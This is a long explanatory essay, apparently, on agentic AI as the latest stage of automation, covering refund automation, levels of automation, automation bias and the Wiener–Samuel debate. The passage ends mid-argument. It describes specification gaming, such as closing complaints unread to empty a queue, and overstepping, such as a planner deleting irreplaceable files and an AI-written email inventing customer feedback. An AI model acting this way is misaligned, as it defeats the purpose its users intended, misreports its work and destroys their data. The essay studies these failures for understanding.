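# Agentic AI as a continuation of computer automation, and the risks of autonomy at scale

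## What agentic AI is and what the claim about it says

Agentic AI means AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little or no human supervision. A person states the result they want, and the system chooses a first step, carries it out, and uses the outcome to decide what to do next. Most such systems now run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. IEEE's *Agentic AI*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association, dates the current form to 2023 and traces the idea to decades of earlier research on autonomous agents. Vendors and researchers still disagree about which products count as agentic.

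Companies already sell these systems for clerical work. *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, describes customer-service software in which an AI agent can look up an order, process a refund and update the customer's record without human intervention. A year later, AWS added three more capabilities to its customer-service agents, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Vendors' descriptions of their own products show what is on the market but reveal little about how well it works. They do make the refund a realistic example, and because people handled refunds long before computers, the agent can be compared with all the earlier ways of doing the job.

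### One refund request, handled five ways

A customer might write to a mail-order kettle shop to say that her £40 kettle arrived cracked and ask for a refund.

In the oldest arrangement, a clerk reads the letter, finds the order, checks the date against a two-page refund policy, pays the refund, and writes back. Much of this is drudgery. An adviser at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue one discount code, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Now the adviser requests the code by typing a prompt instead.

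The shop could instead have a programmer write the policy as rules. If the order number exists, the purchase is less than 30 days old, and the sum requested is no more than the price paid, the program pays. Otherwise it refuses. It runs overnight and processes the day's requests in seconds. Early office technology often did less than this. *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?* (2025) describes workflow systems that mainly managed and coordinated work, whereas more recent tools are meant to take over whole tasks.

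A program of that kind needs access to the inside of the company's systems, and connecting old systems to one another is expensive. Robotic process automation avoids this by using software, called a "robot", that logs in with its own username and password and works through the same screens as the clerk, following steps set out by office staff. Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015), in *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2*, studied an early adopter, the British mobile operator O2. Its 2010 trial covered two processes, moving a customer's number to a new SIM card and applying a pre-calculated credit to a customer's account, which is very close to a refund. The robot handled so many transactions so quickly that the company's fraud team went looking for an intruder. By April 2015 O2 had more than 160 robots handling between 400,000 and 500,000 transactions a month, and an in-house team of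 three had automated 15 core processes.

The shop could instead train a classifier on, say, 50,000 old requests and the clerks' decisions on them. The classifier is a statistical model that gives each new request a score between 0 and 1, estimating how likely a clerk would have been to approve it. The shop's software pays at once if the score is above 0.9, refuses if it is below 0.2, and sends anything in between to a person. People wrote the rest of the software, including the two cut-off points, but nobody wrote the rule that produces the score. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes systems of this type as having limited autonomy and says that the structure of the training data bounds their behaviour.

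A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, with tools that turn its output into actions. The shop's agent can read complaints, search orders, send messages, issue refunds and close cases. The manager types "Clear the complaints queue by Friday" and goes home. The manager doesn't specify which complaint to open first, what to ask the customer or whether to issue a refund.

| Version | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the steps | Who handles the odd case | Who checks the result |
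|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | The managers | The clerk, with the policy to hand | The clerk, or a supervisor | The clerk at the time; a supervisor now and then |
| Written program | The managers | A programmer, in advance | Nobody, unless a rule passes it to a person | Staff who read the morning's report |
| Software robot | The managers | Office staff, in advance, following the clerk's routine | Nobody, unless a rule passes it to a person | Staff who read the robot's log |
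| Trained classifier | The managers, through the examples and cut-offs they pick | A programmer, in advance, except for the score | A person, if the score falls in the middle | Analysts who compare scores with outcomes |
| Language-model agent | A manager, in one sentence | The agent, as it goes | The agent, unless it calls a person | The agent, or a person if the shop assigns one |

All four machine versions are automation, which means having a machine carry out all or part of a task that a person used to do. The program and the robot follow a procedure, which is a fixed list of steps and rules that people write in advance. The language-model agent gets a goal, which is a description of the desired result that leaves the steps open. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction, defining agentic systems as ones that act towards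 a specified goal without "pre-defined behavioral scripts". The managers have a goal in every version, but they give the program or the robot only the procedure.

An agent, in the general sense, is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, a definition that includes many simple devices. Agentic AI is a narrower term for AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision.

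Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person deciding or approving its steps. It differs from running unattended, though people often confuse the two. The business workflows that *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes typically start on an event or a schedule and then run with nobody watching. A refund robot can run this way all night and still have very little autonomy, because people specified every click in advance. The shop's agent has a great deal of autonomy, which the shop can reduce by, for instance, requiring a manager's approval for any refund above £100. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) treats autonomy as the property that separates agentic AI from earlier rule-based systems.

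Ye, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *ProAgent*, argue that robotic process automation left two jobs to people: designing the workflow, and making any decision along the way that requires understanding. In their system, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took over both jobs. In their test, a manager with a spreadsheet of business lines asked the system to post the profit to a chat channel for lines that sell to consumers. For lines that sell to businesses, it was to write a report with suggestions and email it to the manager responsible. GPT-4 wrote a seven-step workflow, in which one step uses a model to read the description of a business line and pick the branch, and another uses a model to write the email. The system correctly sorted an accounting-and-procurement product and an online marketplace.

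The email described customer feedback on the product as "overwhelmingly positive", but the product description that Ye and colleagues print mentions no feedback. The workflow sent the email without a person reading it first. This single demonstration, on one spreadsheet with a 2023 model, shows that such a workflow is possible but gives very little evidence of how often it goes wrong.

Companies also keep using older forms of automation alongside newer ones. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications*, many established workflow platforms now offer ready-made blocks that call a language-model agent, for example to draft a reply to a customer or route a message to the right member of staff. AWS lets its customers turn existing business logic into tools for an agent, so the agent may act by running a conventional procedure.

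A scripted procedure may work better than an agent on a task that doesn't change. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) built a scripted robot and a language-model agent to fetch mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website, which a doctor had been doing by hand. Each system processed 69 patients twice, a week apart. The robot made the right decision about which reports to collect 98.9% of the time, and the agent 96.5%. The robot took 16 seconds per patient and cost 3 cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost 19 cents. The result is limited because the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small, cheap model far behind the best of late 2026. The website was also stable, so the comparison didn't test the usual argument for agents, which is that they cope when a page changes and a script breaks.

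### What the clerk noticed

Human judgement here means a person deciding, at some step, whether an action makes sense and is acceptable in the particular case. A clerk who reads a customer's letter and decides on the refund is exercising this kind of judgement. The programmer who wrote the refund rules also exercised judgement, but about kinds of request imagined months earlier.

Suppose a customer asks for £4,000 back on a £40 kettle. The clerk sees a missing decimal point and pays £40. An anxious customer sends the same refund request three times in a week, and the clerk pays it once. A third customer writes that the handle came off and boiling water scalded her son. The clerk pays the refund that the policy calls for, then tells someone to stop selling the kettle.

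The refund policy covers none of this, and the clerk wouldn't think to write it down. The program refuses the £4,000 request, so an honest customer with a cracked kettle gets nothing. Unless the programmer thought of duplicates, it pays the anxious customer three times. It refunds the scalded family promptly and correctly, but the shop keeps sending out kettles. The classifier has a subtler problem, because its training data contains the results of the clerks' judgement but not the judgement itself. For years the clerks corrected typing errors before recording refunds, so those refunds appear in the records as ordinary £40 payments for £40 kettles.

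Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, described this gap in *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983). She studied an accounting office and concluded that system designers recognise how central procedures are but "tend to ignore the actual work involved in accomplishing those tasks". Her evidence includes a long exchange over a single purchase order, according to AcaWiki's summary of the paper.

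When O2 opened pre-orders for the iPhone, some excited customers ordered more than once. A person processing the orders would probably have realised that each customer wanted one phone, but the software robot shipped several. Wayne Butterfield, who ran the back office, told Lacity and colleagues that even where his team had thought the rules were sufficient, removing people completely meant adding "'common sense' type rules not needed previously". The old rules had never been sufficient, but nobody noticed until the staff who had been making up for them were gone. This is one manager's anecdote, with no count of the phones. The company that sold O2 the software also sponsored the research, which is a reason to discount the study's figures on savings but a weaker reason to doubt an account of the software making a mistake.

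Not every human check is worthwhile. O2 also had people going through hundreds of thousands of orders to find perhaps one that had not gone out. The ordering process was already 99.99% accurate, and Butterfield scrapped the check as pointless.

Unlike the robot, a language-model agent might well notice the missing decimal point. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) counts detecting errors and handling exceptions as part of autonomy, and a model that can read a letter can in principle recognise that a child has been hurt. The agent therefore replaces some of the clerk's judgement. How well it does so remains an empirical question, but some lawmakers are acting before it is settled. From 1 January 2027, a Californian business must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back, as PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service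 Handoffs* (2026) reported.

### Three claims

The common warning about agentic AI is roughly that computers have been taking over people's work for seventy years, that they are now taking over the judgement as well, and that their mistakes will be enormous because they work so fast and in such numbers. Any one of these three claims could be true while the others are false.

The first claim is that agentic AI continues earlier automation. Ye and colleagues make the broadest version of this claim, tracing a line from ancient water wheels through steam engines and software robots to agents. If they are right, decades of experience with autopilots, trading programs and office software are directly relevant to what agents will do. But that experience could mislead as easily as help if agents' ability to choose the steps they take makes them different in kind.

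The second claim is that removing human judgement lets a system reach its goal by harmful methods that nobody foresaw. The manager wanted contented customers but asked for an empty queue. An agent could empty it by resolving every complaint, by refunding everybody, or by closing the cases unread. *AI Agents should not be used as customer service* (2026), an opinion piece on a Bucknell University site, lists targets that a company might set for such a system, such as few cases passed to a human, short handling times, and few refunds approved. A system could score well on any of them while customers fared worse. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose. The claim holds only if systems do find such methods and a person at the right step would have seen the problem and stopped it. The second condition tends to get less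 attention.

The third claim is that scale multiplies the harm. The number of bad outcomes is the error rate times the number of cases handled each day times the number of days before someone notices. A clerk who misreads the policy and handles 60 requests a day, one in twenty of them wrongly, makes 3 mistakes a day. A system that works at the pace of O2's robots, about 15,000 transactions a day, and gets one in a thousand wrong makes 15 mistakes a day, or 450 if nobody checks for a month. But in this example the system is fifty times less likely than the clerk to get any given case wrong. Whether scale makes matters worse therefore depends on how the error rate changes when the system replaces the person, whether the errors are of the same kind, and how long they continue.

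## 1950s to 2003: automating set procedures and leaving people to watch

For about fifty years, computers mostly took over work whose steps people could write down. They did a bookkeeper's sums and connected a telephone operator's calls, while people still drove vans and calmed angry customers. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, explained this pattern by dividing work into routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine tasks, whose rules nobody understands well enough to put into code.

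A task is routine if people can state the rules for doing it, even if the task is hard. Most adults can read a scrawled cheque at a glance, but in 2003 the three economists still classed this as non-routine because nobody could state the rules for it. They borrowed the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell". The kettle shop's clerk also has knowledge of this kind, because they would spot a missing decimal point but never think to write a rule about it.

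| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Information work | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. Computers replace people. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others. Computers make people more productive. |
| Manual work | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace people. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers make little difference. |

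Machines followed written instructions long before electronic computers. The Jacquard loom of 1801 wove patterns from punched cards, and one surviving program uses more than 10,000 of them to weave a portrait of Jacquard. Computers extended the method to information. Autor and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century machinery had increased the demand for clerks, whereas computers could do the clerks' work.

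Engineers could sometimes automate a task that looked non-routine by simplifying its surroundings. A machine could fit a windscreen on an assembly line, where every car arrived in the same position, but it would have struggled in an ordinary garage. Engineers could also automate only part of a job. A cash machine of the period couldn't verify a signature or make polite conversation, but it still replaced much of what bank tellers did. Any informal check a teller had made during withdrawals, such as noticing that a frightened customer was emptying her account with a stranger beside her, was lost when the machine took over.

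The economists put the division of work into a short formula. Output Q depends on routine labour R, computers C and non-routine labour N:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work. R and C are added because a computer can replace a routine worker. Employers will therefore pay no more for routine work than a computer would cost, and if the price of computing halves, so does the routine wage. Non-routine work multiplies the rest, so it becomes more valuable as routine work becomes cheap and plentiful. If β is one half, halving the price of computing doubles the non-routine wage. Some workers then move from routine to non-routine tasks.

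To test this, Autor and colleagues used a US government directory in which examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations on the tasks they involved. They matched the ratings to employment data from 1960 to 1998 and set the 1960 average for each kind of task at 50 on a percentile scale. Between 1970 and 1998, routine information work fell from 53.1 to 44.4 and routine manual work from 53.5 to 49.2. Non-routine analysis rose from 51.9 to 58.7, and managing and dealing with people rose from 50.7 to 62.2.

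The timing fits the theory. Both kinds of routine work grew in the 1960s, and in that decade the industries that would later computerise fastest did not differ significantly from the rest. From the 1970s, these industries generally moved away from routine work faster than others. The model accounts for about 60% of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

The individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern because the ratings are rough stand-ins. Finger dexterity, for example, represents all routine manual work. When the economists used broader combinations of ratings, the link between computers and the decline of routine information work was statistically significant only in the 1990s.

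Jobs also changed while keeping the same titles. The US government's careers handbook for 1976 described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000, it listed training new staff and doing research on the internet among their duties. The management writer Peter Drucker had predicted in 1954 that the new technology would need "tremendous numbers of highly skilled and highly trained men". Automating the routine part of a job left many office workers with more interesting work, but in control rooms and cockpits it often left someone watching a machine.

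### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied seabed machines that a person controls from a distance. A fully autonomous robot was beyond the technology of the time, and controlling every movement by hand was tedious and prone to error. The report described ten levels of automation between those extremes. Later writers condensed its three-page table into the version below, illustrated with a refund at the kettle shop.

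| Level | What the computer does | At the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The clerk reads the letter and works out the refund |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists refund, replacement, repair and refusal |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists refund and replacement |
| 4 | Recommends one option | It recommends a £40 refund, which the clerk then pays |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It pays when the clerk presses "approve" |
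| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | It pays at five o'clock unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It pays and sends the clerk a note |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It pays, and the clerk can look up the payment |
| 9 | Acts, and chooses whether to inform the person | It pays, and reports only refunds that its program marks as unusual |
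| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | It pays, with no report and no way to stop it |

Up to level 4, the person carries out every action. At level 5 the computer acts only with the person's consent, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. From level 7 upwards, the person can respond only after the computer has acted.

A single number for the level of automation may not show which parts of a task are automated, because a computer may gather all the information and make none of the decisions, or the reverse. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level. For instance, a weather radar gathers information automatically, but the pilot chooses a route round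 the storm.

A cash machine is highly automated at all four stages. It reads the card and code, compares the request with the balance, approves or refuses the request, and pays out the money. Bank staff can find the transaction in the records if they look, which puts the machine at about level 8 at every stage.

SUPERMAN, an experimental remote-controlled arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s, is harder to classify. One of its example programs took a nut off a bolt. The operator guided the arm to the nut and entered commands to grip it, turn it half a circle, pull, and measure the resistance. If the resistance was above a set value, the nut was still on, and the arm repeated the sequence. Once the nut came free, the computer returned control to the operator, who could also take over at any time by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

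SUPERMAN belongs near level 1 for gathering information, since the operator found the nut, although the arm measured the force. The computer's analysis was a single comparison, and the operator had made nearly all the decisions in advance by writing the list. Only the action was highly automated, at about level 7, and the operator watched the arm as it moved. The cash machine and the arm both followed set procedures, but SUPERMAN's operator was present, knew what the arm was meant to do, and had just done part of the job by hand.

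The levels describe a design but do not provide a method for choosing one. In commentaries quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Sheridan himself doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science, and expected it to remain mostly a matter of experience and trial and error. Two other contributors, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, thought the whole framework was "approaching a crisis". Parasuraman and colleagues had already warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Moving a task from level 3 to level 7 also changes what the person knows and can still do, which the scale does not measure.

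### The operator's remaining work

Since the 1950s, engineers had often divided work using a "Fitts list", named after the psychologist Paul Fitts. It assigned work that needed speed, force and repetition to machines, and work that needed improvisation and judgement to people. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this was no longer enough, because it ignored how people would stay able to do the work left to them. Her paper dealt mainly with the control rooms of industrial plants.

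She begins with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them. But designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble in a plant. Designers also can't automate tasks they don't know how to specify, so the operator keeps those tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for doing them. In the terms Autor and colleagues later used, the operator keeps only the non-routine tasks.

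Those jobs usually include taking over when the automatic system fails, which requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process's output smoothly to a new level with a few well-judged adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a beginner again. Because something has already gone wrong by the time operators take over, they need to be more skilled and less busy than average.

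Knowledge fades in the same way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. A kettle shop could have the same problem ten years after introducing a refund program, when the last clerk who had handled refunds has retired and the supervisors have only seen the program's reports.

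A person who takes over suddenly also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has been passively watching has no time for this when an emergency starts, and must at first act on very little information.

The operator's remaining job is to watch. Bainbridge cited vigilance research, dating back to experiments published in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what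 they are.

She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," even if the operator is perfectly attentive. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, taking more into account. The operator can't repeat the calculations in time to check them and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, but it is hard to see why human judgement should be good enough for that if it wasn't good enough to make the decision.

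That conclusion is too strong for many cases. A clerk who could never process 15,000 refunds a day can still see that £4,000 is too much for a kettle, because recognising an absurd result may take far less work than producing a correct one. Her argument is strongest where a wrong decision looks as plausible as a right one. It is also strong where the automatic system masks a fault. For example, a controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak will hold the readings steady until it can no longer compensate, so the operator sees nothing unusual until then.

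Bainbridge considered several remedies, most of which had drawbacks. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. They could practise on a simulator, but it couldn't reproduce faults nobody had thought of, so the training would have to teach general strategies. Companies could write emergency procedures, but these couldn't cover everything, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. A computer could make decisions slowly and simply enough for a person to follow, with some loss of efficiency. For failures that develop in seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

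Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. It is hard to persuade a company to spend that money when it bought the system to save on operators.

The paper draws on other people's studies and on things she had seen or heard about, and reports no experiment of its own. She described a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual, which shows that people don't always defer to a machine. She also cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

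More recent work has extended her argument to criticize other practices in safety engineering. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the field tends to treat variation in how people work as a fault to eliminate or control, even though its training, procedures and automation would seldom work without that variation. O2's trouble with duplicate iPhone orders once staff no longer handled them fits this description.

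### Tests in a simulated cockpit

Psychologists began to measure some of these effects in the 1990s. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave 40 people four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers recorded how many of those the participants caught.

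For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability had become what the researchers called complacent, and were substantially worse at catching its failures. This group included people with a less reliable routine as well as people with a more reliable one, so the constancy itself seems to have made them less watchful. A system that occasionally fails in an obvious way may keep its supervisor more alert than one that behaves the same way every day.

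The finding did not hold in a second experiment, where participants had nothing to do but monitor the system. They caught failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. This suggests that competing work caused much of the poor monitoring in the first experiment, and most supervisors outside a laboratory have other work too. The result seems to conflict with the claim that people can't watch a quiet display for long, but the sessions lasted 30 minutes, which is about as long as Bainbridge expected people to stay attentive.

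Complacency of this kind is a failure to notice. Automation bias is the broader tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions without checking them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in an experiment published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. There were 100 such events in all. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could make mistakes and that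 the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six events. Students using it noticed 59% of these on average, while students without it noticed 97%. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 65% of them on average, even though an accurate instrument on the same screen contradicted the aid. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

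Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said that the gap between aided and unaided volunteers "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it didn't. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would still help overall until it was wrong about one time in five.

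That calculation counts every event equally. In a real cockpit, an event that the aid misses might kill people, so a few new errors could outweigh many routine improvements. The calculation also assumes that people would trust a worse aid just as much, which is doubtful. The more often students thought the aid gave bad instructions, the fewer errors of both kinds they made. Those who believed that it made them more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility, made more. These are correlations among 39 students, so they can't establish that trust caused the errors.

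In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether adding another person would help, using 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must check each one. Explaining automation bias to students beforehand was the only measure that helped. It reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

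The result for pairs is limited because the researchers also gave the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to do while they monitored the flight. Pilots do have other duties, and a companion study with professional pilots also found that bias persisted in two-person crews, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison. A colleague whose only job was to check might do better, as people with no other task did in the 1993 experiment.

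Researchers still disagree about what causes the bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses one account that treats it as a mental shortcut and another that treats it as too much trust. Showing people a system's error rate should help if they trust it too much, but people who are saving effort may know the error rate and still not check. The students in the 1999 experiment put the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was really 94%, and followed its mistakes anyway, which is hard to explain by excessive trust alone.

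Their aid was at level 4 on the ten-level scale. It recommended an action, and nothing happened until a student pressed a button, so a log of the flights would contain a human decision for every response. Yet when the aid was wrong, students pressed the button it recommended about two times in three, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. A company can keep a person at level 4 or 5, with full authority to refuse, long after that person has stopped checking whether the action makes sense.

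## 1960 to 1997: giving a machine a goal instead of a procedure

Most computers of the 1950s followed steps that people had written out in full, but an IBM program that played checkers worked out part of its method itself. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, saw this as a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what somebody put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

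A simple game-playing program gives every legal move a score. It measures such things as the pieces gained or lost and the mobility of those that remain, multiplies each by a weight that the programmer chose, and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × pieces gained + w₂ × mobility + …

The program then plays the move with the highest score. A learning version also periodically reviews past games and changes the weights to those that best fit the games it won rather than the ones it lost or drew. The programmer still decides what to measure and what counts as winning, but no longer sets the weights. According to Wiener, such a program could clearly outplay its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

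Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did. But understanding it could take longer than the task, and then criticism would come too late. Similarly, a car can hit a wall before the driver has time to see it and brake. An off switch doesn't solve this, because the person in charge of a very fast machine may not know when to use it. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere in time, they need to be certain beforehand that the goal they give the machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

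He had made a similar point in 1949, in a draft article for the *New York Times*, which never ran it. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts his prediction that machines would do what people asked for, not what they should have asked for.

One of his examples in 1960 was a machine that learns when to press the button in a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game left out something the country cared about, the machine might win by those rules and still destroy the country. In another example, a factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum productivity. The plant makes so many bottles he can't sell that he goes bankrupt before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier.

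The bottle factory supports the point about information, because the owner had the power to stop the machines but didn't know that he should. It doesn't illustrate speed very well, since he could have walked into the warehouse on any day of those six months. It doesn't involve learning either, because a plant following a fixed procedure would have filled the warehouse too. The checkers program did learn, but it could only move pieces on a board. The war machine, which was imaginary, was the only example that combined learning, speed and the power to do harm.

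### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Samuel knew the checkers program well, and a photograph in *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) shows him playing "Samuel Checkers" on an IBM computer in 1959. In his reply, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified, and that it can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed.

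Samuel was right that the machine had no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on one, because the bottle factory in his example ruins its owner without having a will. The two men differed over how reassuring it was that the machine's steps were "derived" from the programmer's goal. A programmer can supply a goal and the rules for deriving steps from it without seeing the steps, and might have forbidden some of them. In the same way, someone can know the rules of multiplication without knowing what 7,919 × 6,841 is. If the programmer had been able to foresee all the checkers program's good moves, the program would have had no advantage over its programmer.

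Samuel's position is stronger as a claim about responsibility. If every intention in the machine comes from a person, then a person is to blame for a bad outcome, but knowing whom to blame doesn't help anyone foresee it. Wiener largely agreed about responsibility, telling an interviewer for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

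Samuel didn't change his mind. In comments he drafted for another mathematician, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. Two decades of mostly useful computing are fair evidence against alarm about computers in general, but much weaker evidence about machines that find their own methods, because most computers in offices and factories during those years ran procedures. Samuel also noted that Wiener had been calm about automation in 1952 because he expected computers to remain severely limited, and that computers had since spread into work Wiener thought was beyond them.

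### What counted as an agent in the 1990s

By the mid-1990s, researchers were building programs, called software agents, to act on a person's behalf in computer networks. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, imagined an agent that would learn that a conference had accepted its owner's paper and start looking into travel without being asked. They also reported a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed their field just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed the rest of AI.

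Pattie Maes, who led the software agents group at MIT's Media Lab, gave one definition of agents in *Artificial life meets entertainment* (1995). They are computer systems that inhabit a "complex, dynamic environment", sense it and act in it autonomously, and so achieve goals or tasks that their designers set. Wooldridge and Jennings described a weak notion of agency, in which a system works without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds promptly to changes, and takes the initiative towards a goal. On the stronger notion, common in AI, researchers also describe or build the system in terms of beliefs, intentions and other mental states.

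Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, complained that several existing definitions of an agent didn't clearly exclude an ordinary payroll program. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, in a way that affects what it senses later. A thermostat meets this definition because when it senses that the room is cold, it turns on the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next. A payroll program doesn't, because the payslips it prints don't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until somebody starts it again.

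| Definition | Is a thermostat an agent? | Is a payroll program an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Maes | Probably not, because the temperature of a room is hardly a complex environment | Unclear, according to Franklin and Graesser |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Probably not, because it doesn't communicate with other agents | Probably not, because it takes no initiative |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes, though a minimal one | No, because its output doesn't normally change what it senses later |

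Franklin and Graesser admitted that their result looked strange, but they wanted the broadest possible class, to which other researchers could add requirements. A thermostat is a safe agent because it can only switch the heating on or off. A system can reach its goal by an unforeseen method only if it has several methods available, and none of the three definitions clearly requires that. Franklin and Graesser treat unscripted action, which they call flexibility, as optional.

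Many products sold as agents had little of this flexibility. In *Intelligent Software*, Maes wrote that commercial agents barely deserved the name because they typically just followed rules the user had written, such as forwarding every email containing the word "meeting" to an assistant. An ideal agent would have a range of methods for handling situations nobody had foreseen.

### How a planner can delete a manuscript

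Researchers at the University of Washington built a "softbot", or software robot, that issued commands to a computer's operating system. Users gave it a goal, and a program called a planner worked out which commands would achieve it. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how such a system could avoid doing harm while obeying orders. The title comes from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law forbids a robot to injure a human being.

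A planner works from descriptions of the available actions, each listing what must be true before the action can happen and what the action changes. Suppose a disk is 95% full and the user asks for usage below 90%. The planner starts from the goal and looks for an action that would achieve it. If that action requires a condition that isn't met yet, such as having an uncompressed copy of a file, the condition becomes a new subgoal, and the planner looks for an action to achieve that. It continues until every condition the plan needs is either true at the start or the result of an earlier step.

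In Weld and Etzioni's 1994 scenario, the softbot gets the disk below 90% full by deleting irreplaceable documents that it hasn't copied to tape. If a file called paper.tex is large enough, the command to delete it is a complete plan. The planner has made no error, because the goal specified only how full the disk could be. The loss of the documents is a side effect, a change that the goal neither required nor prohibited. The scenario was hypothetical, but language-model agents have since deleted real files and databases.

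Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint. Write W₀ for the state of the world at the start, and W₁ to Wₙ for the states after each of the plan's n actions. For any condition C:

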